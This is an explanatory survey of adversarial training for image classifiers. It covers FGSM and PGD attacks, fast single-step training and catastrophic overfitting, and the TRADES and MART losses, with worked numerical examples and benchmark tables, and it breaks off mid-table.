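# Adversarial training of image classifiers: procedures, noise-based and duality-based variants, and the datasets used to test them

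## Adversarial examples and the aim of the training

Adversarial training trains an image classifier to give the right label even when someone has deliberately made small changes to the image. During training, an attack program alters the training images, and the classifier learns to label the altered versions correctly. The method addresses a weakness shared by nearly all classifiers trained in the ordinary way. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that the classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and changed their pixels by less than two brightness steps out of 255 on average. AlexNet then labelled every altered photograph in their figure "ostrich". They coined the term "adversarial example" for an input changed in this way so that the network misclassifies it.

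The classifiers in question are perception networks: neural networks that turn sensor input, here an image, into a label.

### Classifier, loss and gradient

An image enters the network as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The network combines these with its weights, layer after layer, to produce one score per class. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the answer was. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class, so it is near zero for a confident correct answer and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

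Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which shows how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. This gradient shows, for each of the 3,072 pixel values, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient, so attacks are fast enough to run inside a training loop.

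Most of the numbers in this field come from four sets of labelled images. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each in grey and 28 by 28 pixels (784 numbers per image). CIFAR-10, according to Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane and frog, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. STL-10 also has ten classes, but its colour images are 96 by 96 pixels and only 5,000 labelled ones are for training. The version of ImageNet usually used for classification has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training photographs of varying size.

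### Norms and budgets

To limit how much an attacker can change an image, researchers write the change as a list of numbers δ, called the perturbation, measure its size with a norm, and set a maximum size, called the budget (epsilon, ε). The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every pixel value at once, each by at most 8 steps out of 255. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an attacker with an L2 budget can spread the change thinly across the image or concentrate it in one place. Under either norm, the altered image must remain a valid image, with all values between 0 and 1.

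Budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, show that for changes of a fixed size per pixel, the L2 budget equals the L-infinity budget times the square root of the number of inputs. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 everywhere has an L2 length of about 1.74. A change of the same length could instead turn one black pixel completely white and leave the rest of the picture alone. The conversion also means that a fixed L2 budget allows a smaller uniform change per pixel as images grow.

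The budget also has to suit the images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST, about 77 steps out of 255, but only 8 steps on CIFAR-10. The larger budget is defensible for MNIST because each pixel is essentially either ink or background, and people can still read the digits through heavy distortion. A budget of more than half the pixel range is too large, however, because an attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey. An earlier result that Mądry and colleagues cite, 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, therefore cannot reflect real robustness.

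### Threat models and the two accuracies

A budget is one part of a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) regard a defence without a threat model as either unfalsifiable or trivially false. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one, which is harder to achieve (a targeted attack).

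Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network, its weights and its defence, and so can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the network's internals, and either sends it images and observes the outputs or builds adversarial examples against a substitute network in the hope that they transfer. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "gray-box" for everything in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. White-box access is a generous assumption for many deployed systems, but Carlini and colleagues defend it with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. A defence may still keep some values secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image, as long as the attacker may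 know their distribution.

Two percentages then describe a trained classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack is part of the definition because computing the true worst case is usually infeasible for a network of realistic size. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value.

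Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network against several attacks at the 8-step budget, and its accuracy varied widely with the attack. Accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 56.1% under a one-step white-box attack. Under PGD (projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps and stays within the budget), it was 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. When the seven-step attack images came from a separately trained copy of the network, accuracy was 64.2%. When they came from a copy with ordinary training, it was 86.0%, close to the clean figure, so that test alone would overstate the network's robustness.

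Random testing cannot replace an attack because it is likely to miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

Norm budgets are a simplification, as most people who use them concede. In a case that NIST describes, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using gradients. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness within a norm budget does not imply robustness to such changes. They defend the budget because a classifier that fails this narrow test will almost certainly fail wider ones, and because the test is exact enough to measure progress.

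### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose a classifier computes just one score, w·x + b, where x is the image, w holds one weight per input and b is a constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Under an L-infinity budget the attacker's best move is to shift every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and every term in the sum then pushes the same way. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, write the total as ε times m times n, for n inputs and an average weight size of m. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the score moves by

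3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Each input changes the score by only about 0.0003, but together the inputs lower it by 0.96. If a logistic classifier's score started at 0.5, a 62% probability for the correct class, it falls to −0.46, a 39% probability, and the predicted label changes.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides the direction of the change to each input, most contributions cancel and the typical shift is 0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.017, which is about 55 times smaller than the adversarial shift. Szegedy and colleagues saw a similar gap in real networks. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.063 reduced one MNIST network's accuracy to zero, but the network still labelled 51% of images correctly under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable.

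A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but its gradient at a given image can play the same role. This is the idea behind the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

altered image = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

The attacker computes the network's loss on the image for the correct label, then runs one backward pass to get the gradient with respect to the pixels. Each pixel is moved by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, to first order, this raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Under an L2 budget, the best step is in the direction of the gradient, and the loss rises by ε times the gradient's length.

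In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, the method fooled a wide variety of models. On MNIST at a budget of 0.25, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images, and a deeper "maxout" network misclassified 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%. A shallow RBF network, which gives confident answers only near particular points in the input space, misclassified 55.4%, with an average confidence of 1.2% in those mistakes. In the field's best-known example, from the same experiments, a change the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image turned GoogLeNet's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon".

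Their formula overstates the effect of image size. It predicts that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs if weights stay the same size, but in practice designers start networks with smaller weights where a unit has more inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, for common architectures at the start of training, vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so a network is about twice as vulnerable on images with four times as many pixels. In their experiments, this dependence on image size persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, and faded only under strong regularization with an extra penalty on large gradients.

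Researchers still dispute how much of the phenomenon this linear account explains. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight line from an image to its FGSM version and found that it crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, so the network is not strictly linear around the image. However, FGSM only needs the gradient to keep roughly the same signs along that line, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order term dominates in practice. Mądry and colleagues found that at small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to land close to where PGD does, but at large budgets it is not.

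More recent work explains adversarial examples through superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that the packed features overlap, so an attacker can change many of them slightly and the effects add up on one target, as small changes to pixels do. In toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 units, those with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. For a real image network, ResNet18, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, and only through an indirect measure. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. *Why Does Robustness Reduce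 Superposition?* (2026), which still describes the origin of adversarial examples as open, connects superposition to the proposal by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label on clean images but stop doing so under small perturbations. It argues that adversarial training makes the network drop these features. If so, some loss of clean accuracy is to be expected, because the dropped features helped classify clean images.

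### From attack to training

Attacks on classifiers predate deep learning. NIST traces them to work on spam filters in 2004 and to theoretical work in 1988. Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples, demonstrated them on deep image networks, and made a first attempt at a defense. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer, to search for the perturbation of smallest L2 length that produced a chosen wrong label. They also found that adversarial examples made for one network could fool another. When they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, images made for a network trained on one half of MNIST caused a 43% error rate in a similar network trained on the other half, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

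Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it into the training set. A small MNIST network trained this way reached a test error below 1.2% on clean digits, compared with 1.6% under weight decay alone. The gain appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on the result. Goodfellow and colleagues later found that perturbing the input usually worked better in networks whose activations (the outputs of their units) have no upper limit. When they perturbed the hidden layers of such networks, the activations grew until the perturbation was small by comparison.

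In 2013, the main obstacle was computation, because every adversarial example needed its own optimization run. FGSM reduced this to one extra gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues could therefore attack the current version of the network at every training step, and they trained on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on the attacked image. The maxout network's error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence on the images it still misclassified was 81.4%. As a control, they trained the same kind of network with random noise of equal size in place of the attack. Its error was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, which is close to the error without any defence. This is expected because the sign of the noise at each pixel is like a coin toss, so the noise rarely lines up with the directions that most increase the loss.

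Those figures measure resistance to FGSM, the same attack that supplied the training images, and a network can resist one attack without resisting others. Mądry and colleagues therefore set the stricter aim of finding weights that keep the average loss low even when each image carries the worst perturbation the budget allows. If the loss is small for every allowed perturbation of an image, no attack within that threat model can change the label the network gives it.

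## Training on attacked images, step by step

Mądry and colleagues wrote this aim as one formula, which most later work has kept:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label of the image x, and L for the loss. The maximum in brackets, called the inner maximization, is the attacker's search for the worst perturbation δ. The minimization outside the brackets is ordinary training, except that the loss is computed on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues trace min-max formulas of this kind to papers that the statistician Abraham Wald published from 1939 onward.

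The maximum is inside the average, so every image needs its own search. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that finding the maximum exactly is NP-hard, so trainers have to approximate it. More gradient steps give a closer approximation, and most of this section is about what happens when trainers take too few.

### One training step

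The standard approximation is PGD. With a budget ε, a step size α and K attack steps, one training step on a batch of images goes like this:

1. Start each perturbation δ at a random point within the budget by drawing a number between −ε and ε for every pixel value.
2. Run x + δ through the network, compute the loss for the correct label, and run one backward pass to get the gradient with respect to the pixels.
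3. Move every entry of δ by α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Project δ back into the budget: cut entries above ε down to ε, raise entries below −ε to −ε, and keep the altered pixels between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat the gradient, the move and the projection until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Compute the loss on the final attacked images and update the weights once, using the gradient with respect to the weights.

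With K = 1, α = ε and no random start, the attack is FGSM. Mądry and colleagues use only the sign of the gradient because that makes the step size easier to choose. They run the attack once per image in each epoch (one pass through the training set), since the next epoch attacks the image again from a new random start. They compute the loss on attacked images only, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues also included clean images, as do later losses such as TRADES.

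Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs with weights (2, −1), and an attacker can change each input by at most 0.1. For the input (0.5, 0.2), with true class +1, the score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. Because the true class is +1, the score is also the margin by which the classifier is correct, and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.371. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −0.31 × (2, −1) = (−0.62, 0.31), so the attacker lowers the first input and raises the second. The attacked input is (0.4, 0.3), which reduces the margin to 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.474. Because the score is linear, no other change within the budget would raise the loss more.

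Now suppose the attack starts at the random point (0.06, −0.03). One step of 0.1 leads to (−0.04, 0.07), where the margin is still 0.65, so a single step from a random start can fall short of the worst case. A second step overshoots to (−0.14, 0.17), and the projection brings it back to the worst case, (−0.1, 0.1).

The weight update uses the attacked input. With a learning rate of 1, the weights change from (2, −1) to about (2.15, −0.89), and the worst-case loss falls from 0.474 to 0.439. An ordinary update on the clean input would give (2.16, −0.94) and a worst-case loss of 0.444. The adversarial update moves the second weight closer to zero because the attacker raised the second input, which lowers the score of the correct class.

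### Danskin's theorem and its limits

The weight update treats δ as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization from 1967. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one image and φ(θ) for its maximum over the allowed perturbations. Suppose the gradient of g with respect to θ is continuous, and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum. Then

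gradient of φ at θ = gradient of g with respect to θ, taken at δ*.

A small change in the weights can change the worst perturbation, but this shift has no first-order effect on the loss because the perturbation already maximizes it. In the two-input example, δ* stays the same as long as the first weight is positive and the second is negative. A trainer can therefore find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed, and differentiate the loss with respect to the weights.

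Deep networks do not meet these conditions. Most contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so the loss has kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks form a set of measure zero, so training will not hit them in practice. A harder problem is that PGD finds local maxima, which may not be global. They therefore apply the theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the global one. This guarantees progress against the perturbation PGD found, but not against worse ones it missed. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem "does not strictly apply" and relies on the good results in practice.

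Even with a perfect attack, training can also go wrong when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues derived from the theorem that stepping against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) gives a counterexample to this corollary. The problem can occur with a single weight θ. Let the loss be θ × δ, where δ may be −1 or 1, so the worst-case loss is the absolute value of θ. At θ = 0 the two perturbations tie. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the update moves θ below zero. The loss at δ = −1 is then positive, so the worst-case loss has risen from zero, however small the step.

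Latorre et al.'s remedy attacks each image several times and, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), looks for the best weighted combination of the resulting gradients. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training than with PGD, and training was more stable. Most image classifiers in use, however, have ReLU units and batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations using statistics of the batch. Latorre et al. report that plain PGD still does better on these networks and that current theory cannot explain why.

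The case for PGD training is mainly experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The perturbations it found were far apart but had similar losses, with no extreme outliers. During training, the loss on attacked images fell steadily. They conjectured from these results that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but accepted that isolated perturbations with much higher loss might exist.

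### Settings, cost and the first results

A common CIFAR-10 setting today is a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255. Ten steps can move each pixel value by up to 20/255, more than the 16/255 width of the allowed region, so the attack can reach any corner of that region from any starting point within it. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimate that training with K attack steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, because each step needs a forward and backward pass. With ten steps, one epoch on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 550,000 forward-backward passes instead of 50,000.

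Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of 2/255 each. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, ran that training code on their own hardware, and it took almost 83 hours. Training this way on ImageNet required more hardware than most groups had. Shafahi and colleagues cite two earlier projects that needed 53 and 128 graphics processors.

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 attack steps of size 0.01 and a perturbation budget of 0.3. An ordinary network of the same design scored 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on clean digits, 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40-step PGD, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer had any effect, and they acted as thresholds that remove small changes to dark pixels. When the researchers built such thresholds into a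 network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

CIFAR-10 was much harder. The results for their wide network at 8/255 also include the failure that occupied the field for years afterwards:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On 7-step PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

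The FGSM-trained network classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones, but it had no robustness to PGD attacks. FGSM produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network can learn to recognize them and predict the label from the perturbation itself.

### "Free" training and single steps

Every backward pass in PGD training could supply a gradient for the weights as well as the pixels, but PGD uses only the pixel gradient until the attack is over. The "free" training of Shafahi and colleagues uses both gradients, updating the weights and the perturbation after every pass. It moves the perturbation by a full step of ε and repeats the same batch m times before going on to the next. The next batch starts from the previous batch's final perturbation, even though that perturbation was computed for different images. To keep the total number of passes the same as in ordinary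 training, they divide the number of epochs by m.

On CIFAR-10, with each minibatch repeated eight times (m = 8), this method took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. The network scored 86.0% on clean images and 46.3% under 20-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 87.3% and 45.5% for the PGD-trained network. With only two repeats, robust accuracy was 33.4%.

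Wong and colleagues noticed that free training also takes full-size single steps, yet does not fail as FGSM training does. They saw that free training, unlike FGSM training, rarely starts its step at the clean image. So they gave FGSM a random start within the budget, followed by one step and a projection. Each update needs two passes, so an epoch takes about twice as much computation as in ordinary training.

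On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, starting FGSM from a random point instead of the clean image during training raised robust accuracy from 0% to 44.0% under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Lengthening the step to 10/255 compensated for steps that fell short of the edge and raised accuracy to 46.1%. With a step of 16/255, it fell back to 0%.

In their best-known comparison, Wong and colleagues report 6 minutes of single-step training against 80 hours for the original PGD. Most of the speed-up came from lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which cuts the number of epochs. Both changes also speed up PGD. With them, the time to reach 45% robust accuracy was 6.3 minutes for single-step training, 17.4 for free training and 17.5 for seven-step PGD. In a longer run of 69 minutes, PGD reached 50.7%, more than four points above the best single-step result. These CIFAR-10 results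 do not quite support the paper's claim that single-step training is "just as effective" as PGD.

Single-step training still produces robust networks. For small MNIST networks trained at a budget of 0.3, integer programming gave the exact robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1, without depending on any attack. The single-step network reached 96.8% and the PGD network 96.7%. On ImageNet at a budget of 2/255, single-step training reached 43.4% in 12 hours, and free training 43.3% in 52 hours.

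### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues also named the failure that caused the zeros "catastrophic overfitting". During single-step training, the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the single-step attack. This differs from robust overfitting, in which robustness declines slowly late in training.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one training collapse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the pixel gradients at an image and at a random point within the budget. An alignment of 1 means the loss is linear across the budget, the condition under which FGSM finds the worst perturbation. Within an epoch, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, and the gradient at the starting point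 became almost no guide to the loss elsewhere in the budget. FGSM then produced harmless images, so the network was in effect training on clean data. Researchers call this state gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but a weak gradient attack misses them.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the collapse even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and when they set it to zero, alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters that caused the collapse.

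The reason a random start helps is less settled. Wong and colleagues thought it exposes the network to more varied perturbations, including ones inside the budget, not only at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation to a corner during training. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD, so that variety is not necessary. They argue instead that a random start followed by projection makes the perturbation shorter on average, and that the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over short distances. When they stopped both runs before any collapse, plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.4%, close to the 45.6% with a random start.

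On either explanation, the random start only delays collapse. Training with a random start still worked at a budget of 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that at a fixed budget, the random start delayed collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests that the ability to recover from collapse is what matters. Its FGSM runs had no random start, but a few batches of PGD training after each collapse restored robustness. Free training and two-step PGD also collapse, but at larger budgets.

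On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, even with plain FGSM. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs but plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what happened on CIFAR-10. They could not repeat the runs with other random seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that during the collapse the network almost completely loses features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to react to a planted trigger. Here the FGSM perturbation acts as the trigger. Both accounts are compatible with the loss of linearity.

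Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a network with plain FGSM and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights over recent training stayed robust throughout. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, but robustness fell by 69–77%. Pan attributes the collapse to weight drift that the training loss does not correct. However, Pan trained with heavy label smoothing, which keeps the loss high even for correct answers and may hide part of the change. The near-doubling of FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw suggests that the collapse can lower the training loss.

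### Detecting the collapse

The collapse does not show up in the training loss or clean accuracy, so detecting it requires running a stronger attack during training. Wong and colleagues attack one training batch with five-step PGD at the end of each epoch and stop training when accuracy on that batch suddenly drops. This check takes little compute and makes it possible to keep a usable network from a failing run. With FGSM started from the clean image, stopping early gave 38.9% robust accuracy instead of zero, though clean accuracy was only 71.1%.

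The check must not be too weak. In Pan's experiments, robust accuracy measured with a three-step attack with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% after the collapse, while ten-step PGD showed that the network was broken. Ten steps on about 1,000 held-out images each epoch is a sensible minimum. Over 600 epochs of healthy training in Pan's experiments, robust accuracy on such images never fell more than 6.5 points below its previous best, and every collapse began with a fall of at least 9.6 points, which suggests setting an alarm between the two. These numbers come from one family of methods and may not hold for others.

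Checking once per epoch gives no advance warning of the collapse. Pan found a warning only at a finer scale, in the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, when the cosine between the directions of the training attack and of PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Even the ten-step check can fail. In one of Pan's runs, the validation score stayed high after the network had lost its robustness on test images, so a finished network still needs a full test with stronger attacks.

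### Preventing it

If the collapse comes from lost linearity, the direct remedy is to train for linearity. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

penalty = λ × [1 − cos(gradient at x, gradient at x + η)].

Both gradients are with respect to the pixels, η is random noise within the budget, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty depends only on the gradients' direction, not their size. With it, FGSM training did not collapse at budgets up to 32/255, or in runs of 200 epochs. Lowering the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM.

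Adding noise can replace GradAlign's gradient alignment and takes less computation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) first simplified GradAlign by aligning the network's outputs instead of its gradients, then dropped the alignment and kept only the noise. Similarly, N-FGSM, from *Make Some Noise* (2022), adds random noise to the image, from a range that may exceed the budget, and takes the FGSM step from the noisy image. It does not clip the result back into the budget. The noise counts as data augmentation, like random cropping, rather than as part of the attack. Both methods add noise only to the input image, unlike techniques that add it inside the network.

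Shortening the perturbation may be one way that a random start prevents the collapse, but it cannot be the only way, because training with N-FGSM is stable even though its perturbations are longer than plain FGSM's. With a step of ε and independent noise, N-FGSM's average squared change per pixel is ε² plus the variance of the noise, compared with ε² for plain FGSM.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods on the same network (ResNet-18) and schedule (100 epochs), without extra data. The table gives CIFAR-10 averages over three runs at 8/255. AutoAttack, the standard test, is a fixed set of four attacks.

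| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| LIET (2025) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |

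Plain FGSM scores above zero here because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which usually comes before the collapse. FGSM with a random start varied by more than five points between runs. The single-step methods also use weight averaging in this protocol, so the fair multi-step comparison is PGD with weight averaging. Against that baseline, N-FGSM has 2.7 points lower robust accuracy but takes almost three quarters less time. GradAlign is hardly better than N-FGSM and takes three times as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images and more classes, GradAlign took ten hours, compared with eight for PGD, and was less robust than N-FGSM.

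LIET, a single-step method that removes label information from the attack's starting point, comes within half a point of PGD with averaging. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) instead adapts the norm of the attack to the gradient during training, without adding noise, and takes 1.02 times as much compute as FGSM training. However, it needed a noisy start and an extra consistency term to reach 49.6% under AutoAttack on the same benchmark.

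Pan's own remedy relies on the finding that averaged weights stay robust. When validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best, the training program replaces the current weights with their running average. Pan combined this reset with a single-step method that penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. With the reset, robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, matching PGD with averaging in about half the training time. On CIFAR-100, the method reached 27.2%, compared with 26.9% for PGD with averaging.

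Pan calculates that the results, from only four runs, are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The timing of the reset also matters. In one run, an alarm level of 8 points triggered the reset early enough to prevent collapse, and the network finished at 50.6%. With an alarm level of 10 points, the reset came one epoch later, after the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and the same run finished at 7.9%. The reset also cannot rescue plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights drift along with the current ones.

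## Choosing the loss, and what robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Most of the training procedures described so far minimize cross-entropy only on attacked images. Robust networks usually label clean images less accurately than ordinary networks, as in the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues. The choice of loss largely determines how much clean accuracy a network loses and how much robustness it gains.

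### Four losses

Write p(x) for the probabilities that the network gives a clean image and p(x′) for those it gives the attacked version. A subscript y picks out the correct class. The four common losses for one image are:

- plain adversarial training: −ln p_y(x′)
- half-and-half mixture: ½ [−ln p_y(x)] + ½ [−ln p_y(x′)]
- TRADES: −ln p_y(x) + β × KL(p(x), p(x′))
- MART: −ln p_y(x′) − ln(1 − largest wrong-class probability on x′) + λ × (1 − p_y(x)) × KL(p(x), p(x′))

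KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is the sum over classes k of p_k(x) × ln[p_k(x) / p_k(x′)], and it is zero when the two predictions agree.

Plain adversarial training trains the network to correctly classify the worst image the attack can find. The mixed loss, which Goodfellow and colleagues used with FGSM, also rewards confident, correct answers on clean images.

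*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES. The paper splits robust error into ordinary error on clean images and boundary error, which is the share of images that the network labels correctly but that lie within the budget of a decision boundary. The first term of the TRADES loss reduces the ordinary error. The second pushes the boundary away from the images by making the network's outputs on x and x′ similar, and the weight β sets the balance between the two terms. Zhang and colleagues prove that a loss of this form bounds the robust error for two classes, and they extend it to more classes as a heuristic.

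TRADES also changes the attack, using PGD to increase the divergence instead of the loss on the label. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the attack must start from a small random displacement. Because the divergence term contains no label, unlabelled images can contribute to it.

Because the second term does not depend on the label, when the network misclassifies a clean image, the term still pushes it to give the same wrong answer on nearby images. MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training, 2020) weights the divergence term by 1 − p_y(x), which is close to zero for a confidently correct image and close to one for a badly misclassified one. As *A3T* (2022) explains, the term therefore matters mostly around mistakes. The extra logarithm penalizes the probability of the most likely wrong class on the attacked image. *Consistency Regularization for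 Adversarial Robustness* (2021) follows the original MART paper in setting λ to 6.

### The losses on one image

Suppose network A gives a clean image the probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, with the correct class first, and gives the attacked version 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. The attack has succeeded. The cross-entropy on the clean image is −ln 0.80 = 0.223, and the divergence is

0.80 ln(0.80/0.40) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.50) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) = 0.339.

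The TRADES loss is 0.223 + 0.339 = 0.562 with β = 1 and 0.223 + 6 × 0.339 ≈ 2.259 with β = 6. At β = 6, the divergence term makes up 90% of the total.

Network B is more cautious. It gives the clean image 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, and the attacked version 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16, so the label survives. The divergence is only 0.010. If both networks face the same attacked image under every loss, the totals are:

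| Loss | Network A (accurate, fooled) | Network B (cautious, robust) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 0.916 | 0.734 |
| Half-and-half | 0.570 | 0.666 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 0.562 | 0.608 |
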